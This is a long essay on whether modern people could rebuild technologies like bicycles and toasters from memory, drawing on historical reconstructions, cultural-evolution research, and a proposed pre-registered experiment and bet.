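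| Wire | Softens the steel and pulls it through smaller and smaller holes | A hard plate with smooth, tapered holes | The wire splits |
| Rough balls | Cuts short pieces and hammers each one between two hollow dies | A matching pair of hard dies | Folds in the metal later flake off |
| Hardening | Heats the balls to about 800 °C, drops them in oil or water, then warms them to about 200 °C | A steady fire and a way to judge temperature | Soft balls dent and brittle ones crack |
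| Grinding | Rolls the balls between grooved iron plates with oil and emery, a hard mineral powder | A lathe to cut the groove, flat plates, emery | The balls come out oval |
| Measurement | Sorts the balls by size | A gauge that shows hundredths of a millimetre | One large ball carries most of the load |

In 1200, European smiths could do the first step, and wire makers supplied iron wire for chain mail. Craftsmen in India and Central Asia could melt steel in sealed pots, but European steelmakers did not master this until the eighteenth century. A traveller in England would therefore do best to buy steel from a merchant.

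The balls in a bearing have to be almost exactly the same size. Pressing a 6.35-millimetre steel ball between two flat, hardened plates with a force of 100 newtons moves the plates only about a hundredth of a millimetre closer together. A ball that is a hundredth of a millimetre too big must therefore carry about 100 newtons, the weight of ten kilograms, before its neighbours carry anything. In the curved groove of a real bearing, it carries even more. A bearing with such a ball will spin smoothly on the bench, but damage will appear after weeks of riding.

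This accuracy would be easier to reach in 1200 than it sounds. During grinding, the largest balls carry most of the pressure and wear fastest, which evens out the batch. The maker also doesn't need to know how big the balls are, only that they match, and can check this by rolling them along two metre-long rails. If the gap between the rails starts slightly too narrow for a ball to fall through and widens by one millimetre from end to end, a ball that is a hundredth of a millimetre larger will roll one centimetre further before it drops.

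The rails must be very straight. A patient worker can make flat surfaces without a more precise tool by rubbing three metal plates together in pairs and scraping off the high spots. The method needs three plates because two can match when one is slightly domed and the other hollow, but three can match in every pairing only if all of them are flat. A magnet helps the worker judge when steel is hot enough to harden, because steel stops attracting it at about 770 °C, slightly below the right temperature.

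A traveller who knew these tricks could skip a lot of the history of precision engineering. However, most are machinists' tricks that general knowledge rarely includes. The balls also need hard, round rings to run in, which may be harder to make than the balls. Somebody has to do the smelting, steelmaking, wire drawing and smithing. Seven years was a common length for an apprenticeship, so learning all four trades properly would take 28 years. The traveller wouldn't need to master every part of each trade, but hiring four craftsmen would still be much quicker.

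The American machinist David Gingery showed in the 1980s how much one trained person can build when others have already done the first few steps. He melted scrap aluminium in a charcoal furnace and cast the parts of a lathe in sand. He then used the lathe to help build other machine tools. This is bootstrapping, or using each new capability to gain the next. But others had already smelted his aluminium, and he could buy bolts, steel bar and an electric motor.

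### The toaster

Thomas Thwaites, a London design student, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He first bought the cheapest one he could find, for less than £4, and took it apart. Usborne's *How to make a toaster* reports that it had 404 parts and at least 36 materials, while Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009) puts the number of materials at nearly 100. Thwaites had nine months, so he settled for five: iron, copper, nickel, mica and plastic.

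He fetched a suitcase of iron ore from a mine that had become a tourist attraction. A professor of mining sent him to the library, where the undergraduate textbooks on metallurgy were useless to anyone without a smelting plant. He found a usable method in one of the earliest printed books on metallurgy, which was in a history of science library. In his talk *How I built a toaster* (2010), he concludes that the smaller the scale he worked at, the further back in time he had to look. His experience supports Grace's claim that current knowledge leaves out the older steps, but it also shows that a library can preserve them.

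Thwaites built a furnace from a chimney pot and a leaf blower. After a day and half a night, he had a magnetic lump that shattered when he hammered it. He then found a 2001 patent on smelting with microwaves and made a piece of iron the size of a 10p coin in a kitchen microwave. He repeated this until he had enough iron, wrecking three ovens. The microwave oven was Grace's example of something that nobody could introduce in 1200, and Thwaites used one to make a much simpler machine. In Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009), he says he would probably have succeeded with the furnace after a few more tries. That seems right, since medieval smelters managed it with less.

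He had to improvise with most of the other materials too. He extracted copper from mine water by running mains electricity through it, and dug mica out of a Scottish hillside with a penknife. The nearest nickel mine he could find was in Siberia, so he melted Canadian coins. BP would not give him a jug of crude oil to make plastic from. He tried potato starch instead, but snails ate some of it and the rest fell apart, so he melted down plastic rubbish.

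The finished toaster had 28 parts and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times as much as the original. Thwaites had travelled 2,000 miles to make it. At his rate of progress, making all 404 parts of the original would have taken nearly eleven years. When he plugged it in, the heating element melted after half a second according to Usborne, or about five seconds according to Thwaites, and the bread got warm at best.

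One likely cause is a hidden fault in the choice of metal. Toaster elements are usually nichrome, an alloy of nickel and chromium. At room temperature, pure nickel has only about a fifteenth of nichrome's resistance, so a nickel wire of the same length and thickness draws about fifteen times the power at first. Thwaites planned to try again on America's 110-volt supply, which would have cut the power to about a fifth.

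On his web page about *The Toaster Project* (2010), Thwaites admits that he "cheated quite a lot". He had meant to use only pre-industrial tools but found it impossible. He also had Wikipedia, professors to consult and a finished toaster to copy, so the project tested knowledge much less severely than a strict reconstruction would. It was a harder test of materials than most of the historical rebuilds. It is good evidence of how much work goes into a £4 toaster, but weaker evidence of what one person can achieve, because he was a beginner in every trade and made only a few attempts at most of the steps.

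### Do complex tools need a large population?

Some anthropologists think that people need a large community even to keep the technology they have. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, bases his case on Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians on the other side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from later periods.

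Henrich explains the loss with a model in which each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Copies are usually worse than the original by an amount α, but luck and experiment spread the results, and β measures how widely. The best of *N* learners beats the usual result by β(0.577 + ln *N*) on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average change in skill per generation is therefore

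−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

A group loses skill through poor copying and gains it by having many learners, because one of them may do better than the teacher. Skill grows only if *N* is larger than *e*^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is eight times β, as for a hard skill, a group needs about 1,700 learners to keep the skill. Average skill rises by about 0.9β per generation with 4,000 learners, but falls by about 0.5β with 1,000. For an easier skill, with α only five times β, groups of both sizes improve. A shrinking population could therefore lose its most difficult crafts while getting better at simple ones. Henrich puts the number of learners in Tasmania at roughly 800 when Europeans arrived, and says that Tasmanian stone tools did improve a little.

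One commenter in the 2020 thread claimed that the difference between being alone and having two dozen companions is larger than the difference between having two dozen and a million. Henrich's formula implies the opposite, since going from one learner to 24 adds 3.2β and going from 24 to a million adds 10.6β. But the commenter was thinking about staying alive and gaining influence, for which the first few companions surely matter more.

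In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute both the model and the Tasmanian evidence. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill if everyone does so. They also say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made these by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than making the baskets and bark canoes that Tasmanians kept making.

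Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only a fraction *p* of the time, skill changes *p* times as fast, but the population needed to maintain it is the same. Population stops mattering only when *p* is zero. They cite evidence that people learn from their parents first and later copy others who do better. This seems to answer the criticism of the model well, but they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little depended on it. Tasmania is weak support for the theory without a reply on the bone points.

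Comparisons between other societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that also tested another explanation, and only two of them supported population size. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

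Henrich and colleagues object that many of these studies used census figures, whereas the theory is about how many people share information. A small group that trades with its neighbours may learn from thousands of people. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody has recorded who learned from whom.

Specialization may better explain why complex technology needs many people. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies can divide the work, so each person spends more time practising fewer skills. This could make tools more complex even though fewer people learn each craft. Specialization also fits the ball bearing better than Henrich's model does, because a village of 1,700 people who all practised the same craft would still have nobody to draw the wire.

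Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes one in which Maxime Derex's team showed 366 male students how to make a virtual arrowhead or fishing net. The students then made their own over 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The larger groups preserved more of what they had learned and made more improvements.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result when they had 543 students build paper planes. In each of eight rounds, new participants studied one, two or four planes from the round before and then built their own. Other students worked alone and built eight planes each.

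| Who built the planes | Change in average flight distance from round 1 to round 8 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | +1.38 metres |
| New people, each seeing one earlier plane | +1.21 metres |
| New people, each seeing two earlier planes | +0.22 metres |
| New people, each seeing four earlier planes | −0.23 metres |

The students who saw more planes had better examples but copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suspect the students had too much to remember. Derex's participants could choose a single design by its score, whereas Fay's had to look at every plane. A large group may therefore help only when people can find the best example and concentrate on it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, reports that improvements are more likely to build up in larger groups or in groups whose members are only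 partly connected.

The students who worked alone, a group that Derex's rolling-wheel experiment lacked, are the most relevant to Habryka's claim. In the paper-plane experiment, they did at least as well as the chains of newcomers. Fay and colleagues urge caution about the comparison because a lone builder gains practice that each newcomer lacks, but a person rebuilding a bicycle would gain that practice too. Still, a paper plane needs only one material and no tools, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes other people necessary.

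### Rebuilding after a collapse

In 2019 and 2020, a researcher who studies global catastrophes drafted an estimate of how quickly survivors could rebuild if they had lost industry and farming and lived by hunting and gathering. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to rebuild civilisation from scratch, supervised the work. The researcher later published it with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong.

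The author expected farming to return within years if the climate stayed stable, because several societies had invented it independently. Industry was the harder case because the industrial revolution happened only once. They guessed it would take 10,000 years on average if history ran again, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. They then estimated how much faster the survivors would be.

| What differs the second time | Effect on speed |
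|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover goods and scrap | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives roughly 100 to 3,700 years. A more pessimistic starting point of 90,000 years gives 1,000 to 33,000.

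The author called the largest factor, institutions and values, very speculative. Without it, the main estimate becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Even with it, the estimate's range is too narrow, because it is calculated from the 10,000-year average and leaves out the uncertainty around that average. Dividing the ends of the 500-to-30,000-year range instead gives 6 to 11,000 years.

The factor for knowledge looks too low. Saga's engineers used one good book to build a kind of furnace in two years that had taken Europeans generations to develop, which is far more than a doubling of speed. But they already had metalworkers, and the survivors in this scenario might not. The author expected plenty of books to survive, since the world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

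Readers of the draft were often more optimistic. One estimated that reindustrialising would take about 200 years, with at most 100 to reach something like ancient Athens and another 100 for a city like that to industrialise with the help of old machines and diagrams. This reader thought that most of the time in the past had gone into inventing things. Another expected that ten years after most collapses, technology would be set back only to "well into the 20th century", but had in mind a world where tractors, fuel and cornfields remained. Someone else replied that earlier generations had already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and phosphate rock.

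These estimates differ so much largely because people assume different things would survive the collapse. Surviving examples don't always help. Builders in Europe mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures for centuries, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. But scrap would let survivors melt metal without smelting ore, and some pieces would be far more useful intact. According to the draft, it took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screws. A survivor who found one long, accurate screw in a scrapyard could use it to cut many others, but a traveller to 1200 would have to make the first one.

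## How should the claim be tested?

The historical cases show that some people have rebuilt machines from partial knowledge, but nobody counted everyone who tried. An experiment could count every attempt, and a commenter in the 2020 thread suggested one. People would spend a week in one place building something familiar that they have never studied, such as a bicycle. One group would have modern tools, and another would have to use older methods. The commenter guessed that even the group using older methods would build a rough but working version if the object was simple enough.

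With two more groups, the same experiment could also measure the effects of time and information.

| Group | Time | Equipment | Reference books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Five minutes | Pencil and paper | No |
| Modern tools | One week | A present-day workshop | No |
| Older tools | One week | A workshop like those of 1200 | No |
| Books | One week | A present-day workshop | Yes |

The modern-tools group differs from the older-tools group only in its workshop, and from the book group only in having no books. The effect of time is harder to measure, because the drawing group has neither a workshop nor a week. To separate the two, everyone in the week-long groups could spend the first day with only paper, card, string and sticks, and hand in a drawing that evening. Comparing those drawings with the five-minute ones would test Habryka's original claim. Another drawing at the end of the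 week would show what people had learned by building.

The books should cover mechanics, carpentry and metalwork but not bicycles or motorcycles, because someone with a bicycle manual would be following instructions, as Saga's engineers did.

A week may be too short for anybody. Thompson needed 560 hours for his wooden bicycle, and he knew what he was making. So the organisers should first ask a few professional bicycle builders to try the task in each workshop. If the professionals can't finish in a week with the older tools, a beginner's failure there isn't evidence that the beginner lacks knowledge, and everyone needs more time.

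### Who takes part

Grace's claim was about modern people in general, so a random sample of adults would test it. Habryka's was about himself, so testing it would need people chosen for being capable, by some rule unrelated to bicycles, such as their scores on a reasoning test. For both tests, the organisers should invite people without mentioning bicycles, since an advertisement for bicycle builders would attract hobbyists and let them study beforehand.

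The closest existing experiment tested this with stone tools. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022) tested 28 people, one at a time, for up to four hours. Each had a glass hemisphere, a river cobble and a block of granite, and could win money by opening a box tied shut with a rope. The recruitment notice described a study of problem-solving, and the experimenter followed a script that never mentioned cutting. Participants answered questions about their experience with stone tools only afterwards, so the questions couldn't give them the idea.

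Twenty-five of the 28 participants had never seen anyone make a stone tool. All 25 discovered at least one of the techniques that early toolmakers are thought to have used, and 22 made a cutting tool and used it without further help. Most had seen finished stone tools, but two had never heard of them, and both succeeded. The experimenters did make the task easier by using glass, which breaks predictably, and by making anyone who opened the box without cutting the rope look for another way.

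Snyder and colleagues graded experience from 0, for people who knew nothing of stone tools, to 4, for people who had made them. A bicycle version might look like this:

| Grade | Experience |
|---|---|
| 0 | Has never ridden a bicycle |
| 1 | Rides but leaves repairs to others |
| 2 | Has changed a chain or adjusted brakes |
| 3 | Has taken bearings apart or built a wheel |
| 4 | Has built a frame or worked as a mechanic |

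Habryka would be grade 2. The main result should probably cover grades 0 to 2, with the others reported separately. People who have just failed may play down their experience when asked about it afterwards. The organisers could reduce this problem by also including a few questions about bicycle repair in a long list of hobbies in the application.

The organisers should measure workshop skill separately from knowledge of the product, because a welder who has never repaired a bicycle knows little about bicycles but has a big advantage in making one. They could sort participants by skill with a short practical test, such as cutting two pieces of wood and joining them squarely, and then assign people at each skill level to groups by lot, so that skilled people are spread evenly.

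### Keeping the answer out

Habryka stayed indoors because there were bicycles in his backyard. The experiment needs a site with no bicycles in view, no phones and no internet, where participants both work and sleep. They also need separate rooms, because otherwise one person who remembers that spokes must be tight could help the others.

Rules alone won't prevent all use of forbidden help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners worked alone in a laboratory over eight weeks. Half could use the internet and AI language models, and half only the internet. The organisers blocked AI tools, email and messaging on the devices they supplied, and forbade homework. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group still said they had occasionally used AI. Because the survey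 had asked about this, the organisers could check whether leaving those four out changed any of the conclusions, and it did not.

The materials can also give away the answer, as a crate with two spoked wheels, a chain and a saddle would. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not what to use, and made them choose from an inventory that included irrelevant items. A bicycle experiment could have a stockroom of several hundred things, none of them sold for bicycles. A modern stockroom might hold steel tube, plywood, garden hose, industrial chain and ball bearings. An older one would have seasoned timber, iron bar, leather, rope and tallow. One commenter in the 2020 thread pointed out that usable bicycles depend on ball bearings, which riders rarely see. A log of requests would show, for example, how many people thought to ask for them.

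Most participants will never have used a forge, so the older-tools group could fail for lack of a blacksmith's training. The traveller in Grace's scenario has cooperative local craftsmen, so the organisers could give each participant in this group, say, ten hours of a craftsman's time, provided that each participant in the modern-tools group gets ten hours of a machinist's. But the craftsmen have seen bicycles too. They would have to make exactly what participants ask for, without comment, and someone should review recordings of the conversations for hints.

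### Building, simulating or asking

Participants can test their ideas by building them, by simulating them on a computer, or by describing an experiment and asking an expert what would happen. The Nth Country Experiment used the last method, which is quick and safe but leaves out the practical difficulties.

People can fail even when they get clean results immediately. In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, Dunbar (1989) gave 20 students a simulated laboratory and up to 90 minutes to work out how some genes control others. During training, they had seen genes that switch others on. In the test, the controlling genes kept the others switched off until a nutrient was present. All 20 students began by looking for a gene that switched others on. Five worked out that the controlling genes were blocking the others, and only two of those five also explained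 how the parts had to be arranged. Students ran an average of 16 of the 120 possible experiments, and those who succeeded ran about as many as those who failed. The successful students succeeded by trying to explain the surprising results instead of continuing to look for the result they wanted.

Of the 20 people in Dunbar's study, 25% succeeded by the looser standard and 10% by the stricter one. A bicycle experiment that reports a single percentage would be of little use unless it also states exactly what counts as success.

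Simulation has the opposite problem from Dunbar's laboratory, because modelling software may contain engineering knowledge that the participant lacks. A warning that a tube will buckle, for example, gives away part of the answer. For a bicycle, participants should build a real one, with as many attempts as they like. The organisers should record the day each person first passes each test. If the number of people who have passed is still rising on the seventh day, the deadline caused some of the failures. Snyder and colleagues could tell that four hours was plenty because people took about 21 minutes on average to first try something that could have made a tool.

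Building also matters because results on paper may not carry over to the workshop. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. In Hong's laboratory, 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of people without it completed the main sequence of tasks. The two studies used different tasks and different people, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a good reason not to assume that a correct drawing will lead to a working bicycle.

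The same participants can provide evidence on all five levels of the claim. Their drawings test level one, and an expert's judgement of those drawings tests level two. The modern workshop tests level three, and the older workshop tests level four. For level five, the organisers could ask people with a two-kilometre errand to try each finished machine once, then see who chooses to ride it again instead of walking.

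### Measuring a homemade bicycle

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces safety rules for bicycles, including how to test them, and summarises the rules in *Bicycle Requirements Business Guidance*. They suit shop bicycles but would be hard for a wooden one to meet, so the experiment needs a basic standard for a bicycle that works and a higher one for a bicycle good enough to sell.

| Measure | Basic pass | Higher pass |
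|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 km in six minutes with a 68 kg rider | 4 miles with no failure or loose part |
| Load | The rider | The rider and 20 kg of luggage |
| Steering | One turn each way without a foot on the ground | Stable handling for all 4 miles |
| Braking | Stops within 5 metres from 10 km/h | Stops within 15 feet from 15 mph |
| Rough ground | None | Five passes at 15 mph over 100 feet of raised strips |
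| Hours before failure | Record only | 50 hours on rollers under load |
| Hidden faults | Record only | No fault that an expert calls dangerous |

The higher marks for distance, steering, braking and rough ground come from CPSC. The other figures are illustrative, and the professionals' trial would show whether they are reasonable. The basic distance mark requires 10 km/h, about twice walking speed.

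The American rules define a human-powered bicycle as a two-wheeler with a driven rear wheel. That excludes Drais's running machine and the Michaux velocipede. The organisers could let any two-wheeler count for the basic pass and report separately how many meet the definition.

Stopping from 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) within 15 feet (4.6 metres) takes a deceleration of 6.7²/(2 × 4.6), or about 4.9 metres per second squared. This is half of *g*, close to the 0.6 *g* at which a modern bicycle's back wheel starts to lift. If the rider sits almost above the front wheel, the back wheel starts to lift at 0.2 *g*, so the machine can't pass the test however good its brakes are.

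Small errors in speed matter because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A bicycle that stops in 14 feet from 14 mph seems to pass, but from 15 mph it would need 14 × (15/14)², or about 16 feet. Marlowe, in *The CPSC Road Test of Bicycle Braking Performance*, ran the test on 15 bicycles and found this kind of correction necessary. He also warned that the test rider could get hurt. The danger is surely greater on a bicycle newly built by a beginner, so the first run should use a weighted dummy instead of a rider. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for braking system* (2019) includes a useful preliminary check. Testers squeeze the brake lever at least ten times, with a force of up to 445 newtons, and look for cracks or slipping parts.

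The expert who judges hidden faults should not know which group made each bicycle. Hong and colleagues could easily hide this from their assessors because participants handed in samples under code names, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples before assessment. A bicycle is harder to disguise, since anyone can tell wrought iron from steel tube. The expert can still compare the modern-tools and book groups blind, because both use the same stockroom. Including some of the professionals' bicycles would stop the expert from assuming that every machine is a beginner's work. Two experts should list faults independently, and the hours on the rollers would then show whose predictions were right.

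### How many people

Suppose 12 of 20 people pass. The best estimate of the success rate is 60%, but another 20 people from the same population could easily do better or worse. A standard way to express this is Wilson's 95% interval, whose ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.584 ± 0.197. In the long run, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

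| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 21% to 100% |
| 0 successes in 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 12 successes in 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 24 successes in 40 | 45% to 74% |
| 60 successes in 100 | 50% to 69% |

So 12 successes in 20 wouldn't even settle whether most people can do it.

The interval for a single success is too generous if that person volunteered, because the formula assumes a random draw from the population. People who volunteer to spend a weekend rebuilding a bicycle are likely to be unusually confident or handy. If Habryka had succeeded, that would have been very weak evidence that other people could. A single success does refute the claim that nobody can do it. Snyder and colleagues argue similarly that one untaught person making stone tools is enough to show that teaching isn't strictly necessary.

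Comparing groups takes more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual threshold where chance alone produces a false alarm 5% of the time, each group needs roughly

7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. If 60% of the modern-tools group would succeed, the numbers are as follows.

| True success rate with older tools | People needed in each group |
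|---|---|
| 20% | About 20 |
| 30% | About 40 |
| 40% | About 95 |

Forty people in each week-long group seems a sensible compromise. The 120 builders would work 56 hours each, or 6,720 hours in total, which is manageable given that Hong's trial had nearly 24,000 scheduled hours. The drawing group could have 100 people because it costs almost nothing.

These calculations depend on success rates guessed in advance, and the guesses are easy to get wrong. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the main sequence, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The true rates were so much lower that the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect. A pilot with about ten beginners would help catch the worst mistakes. If the true rate were 5%, though, all ten would fail about 60% of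 the time, so the pilot couldn't reliably show whether a task was very hard or impossible.

Measuring partial progress protects against this. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps and found that people with AI got further on 21 of them, a difference the final pass rates did not show. For a bicycle, the organisers could record who gets a wheel to turn, the front wheel to steer, and the pedals to drive a wheel, and who rides ten metres.

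People who leave early should count as failures. If 40 people start, 12 succeed and 10 leave early, the success rate is 30%. Excluding the 10 would raise it to 40%, even though they may have left because their bicycles were going badly.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, pass marks and planned analysis before collecting any data. Without it, researchers can look at seven measures and report only the one that came out well. Even if the groups were identical and the measures independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30).

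The main outcome could be the share of participants in the modern-tools group, at experience grades 0 to 2, who reach the basic pass for distance, load, steering and braking within the week. The record should also state how the organisers will handle problems such as a participant accidentally seeing a bicycle or injuring a hand.

Even a careful trial may need to change its rules. Hong and colleagues lowered one pass mark after the study had ended, but before they knew which results belonged to which group. The comparison between groups stayed fair because they couldn't favour either one, but lowering a pass mark can only raise the success rate. The dispute between Habryka and his critics is mostly about the success rate, so researchers running a bicycle experiment should set the pass marks after the pilot and not change them again.

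### Taking away more knowledge

In *Truly Part Of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, suggests that people check their understanding of a fact by asking whether they could work it out again if it were deleted from their minds. The more knowledge is deleted, he says, the stricter the test. He thinks he could prove the Pythagorean theorem again if he forgot every proof of it. If he forgot the theorem too, he is less sure he would notice that there was anything to prove, though he thinks he could manage if someone showed him a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and told him that the third side was calculable. He doesn't know whether he would invent the idea of proof if he had never met it.

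The same steps apply to a bicycle. A person who has lost only the instructions can still examine a bicycle in the street. A person who has also lost the example has to rely on memory, as in the main experiment. If they also forget its shape, they know only that people can travel on two wheels under their own power. Without even that knowledge, they have only the wish to travel faster than they can walk.

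In *The Island Test for Cumulative Culture in the Paleolithic*, Tennie, Braun and colleagues (2016) imagine the most extreme deletion of knowledge, in which a child of early toolmakers grows up alone on an island with the right stones and a reason to use them. They ask whether the child would make the same tools. Nobody could run this test, and it would be too strict for the claim about general knowledge, because that claim is about someone who grew up among other people and their machines.

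Adults can't forget bicycles to test whether they could reinvent them, but AI researchers can keep chosen texts out of a model's training. Memory can also help people without their noticing. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described working out the quadratic formula from scratch, but admitted being unable to tell how much faint memories had guided the work.

Experimenters can instead remove the labels from the data, as Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon did in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave 14 people the planets' distances from the sun and orbital periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's third law, that the period varies as the distance to the power of 3/2, and a fifth came close. The 95% interval for 4 in 14 runs from 12% to 55%, so the result shows that some people can find the law but gives only a rough idea of what proportion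 can. The participants also had a big advantage over Kepler, because someone had already picked out the two relevant variables and asked for a law.

It may be better to grade knowledge of a machine by choosing one that most people have never heard of and revealing information about it in stages. The hydraulic ram is a good candidate, and a hardware store sells everything needed to build one. The ram uses the flow of a stream to pump some of the water higher than the stream, without an engine. Water runs down a pipe until a valve slams shut, and the sudden pressure forces a little of the water through a second valve and up a narrower pipe.

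| Group | What participants learn at the start |
|---|---|
| Job only | What the device should do |
| Possible | Also that working devices exist |
| Appearance | Also what one looks like from outside |
| Principle | Also, in a paragraph, how it works |

Comparing how long these groups take would directly test the thread's estimate that knowing a thing is possible gets a person 90% of the way there. But people in an experiment assume that the task can be done, so the job-only group would effectively know it's possible too. To avoid this, the organisers could give everyone several tasks and truthfully warn them that some are impossible.

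### From a bicycle to a chip

An experiment with one object tests only one technology, however many people take part. A good result for bicycles could be compatible with almost no success for something larger. Suppose that 60% of people rebuild a bicycle, that this depends on getting seven parts right, and that each part is equally hard and independent of the others. The success rate for each part is then 0.6^(1/7), or about 93%. For a machine with 100 parts of the same difficulty, the success rate would be 0.93¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in a thousand. This estimate is too pessimistic for people who can retry each part until it works, since mistakes then delay the project instead of ending it.

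The parts of other machines vary in difficulty. A useful set of test objects would vary in how much of each one a user can see, how long a chain of tools it requires, and how clearly a failed attempt reveals its cause.

| Object | What a user can see | What the builder must make or obtain | Feedback from a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutcracker | Everything | Two levers and a hinge | Immediate and clear |
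| Bicycle | Most of it | Wheels, bearings, a drive | Clear for visible faults, slow for hidden ones |
| Pin lock | A keyhole | Small pins and springs, accurate holes | Immediate, but the cause is out of sight |
| Ballpoint pen | The tip | A tiny round ball in a close-fitting socket, thick ink | Immediate, but ball, socket and ink all cause similar faults |
| Microwave oven | A box with a door | A vacuum tube that generates microwaves, and several thousand volts to run it | None until nearly everything works, and potentially fatal |
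| Computer chip | Nothing useful | Extremely pure silicon and machines that print microscopic patterns | Only after a long series of steps, and only with instruments |

The test includes the lock and the pen because they have few parts. If people build bicycles but not pens, the number of parts can't be the main obstacle, and precision probably is. If they build pens but not locks, it is probably because they have never seen inside a lock.

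The objects should be ranked by difficulty using results from a pilot, because expert opinion is not a safe guide to which ones are hard. In Hong's trial, experts expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it. The same people mostly failed at later tasks that were harder than they looked on paper.

Someone also has to choose the objects, and they could pick ones that favour their own view. To prevent this, the organisers could sort a household catalogue into classes by the features in the table and draw two or three objects from each class at random. With 120 builders and six objects, each object would have 20 builders and an interval as wide as 39% to 78%. That much uncertainty is acceptable if the aim is to learn about technology in general, but not if the aim is to settle a question about one object, such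 as the bicycle.

Participants could not build a chip in a week, and a microwave oven's power supply is too dangerous for beginners to experiment with. For these objects, participants could describe experiments to an expert, who would tell them the results, but this would test level two at most. Even a perfect chip design on paper would not test whether participants could purify silicon or build the machines that print chips. Grace doubted that a chip engineer sent back to 1200 could make much progress, because chips depend on too many layers of other technology like these.

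## How can a bet on the claim be written and settled?

A bet needs only one builder and one person who doubts them, while the bicycle experiment would occupy 120 builders for a week each. To bet, both sides must also agree on what counts as success and stake money on their views, which people in a comment thread can avoid doing.

A demanding test of a stated probability is whether the person who gives it would take either side of a modest bet at the matching odds. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in *Betting odds* (2015), suggested this test for Nate Silver, whose election model made Barack Obama the favourite by between 3 and 4 to 1. Likewise, someone who gives Habryka a 90% chance of success should be willing to stake $900 against $100 on his success, or $100 against $900 on his failure. Nobody should offer Habryka the bet on failure, because he could win it by doing nothing.

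One bet provides very little evidence about people in general. Suppose someone estimates that half of capable adults could rebuild a bicycle, based on evidence about as strong as ten successes in 20 attempts. One more success would raise their estimate to 11 in 21, or 52%. It should rise even less if the builder volunteered.

### What the odds reveal

A person who stakes *a* dollars to win *b* dollars breaks even on average if their chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the bicycle bet, each side staked $500, so the break-even chance was 50%. The bet therefore showed only that Habryka and his opponent had estimates on opposite sides of 50%, not how far apart those estimates were.

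Long Bets, a public registry of predictions, has the same limitation. It requires even odds and at least $200 from each side, according to Gwern Branwen's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. A comment under Jeff Kaufman's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) quotes Branwen's count of expired predictions, in which false ones outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. The predictors presumably thought they were more likely right than wrong, so as a group they were overconfident. But the even odds don't show whether they were 55% sure or 95% sure.

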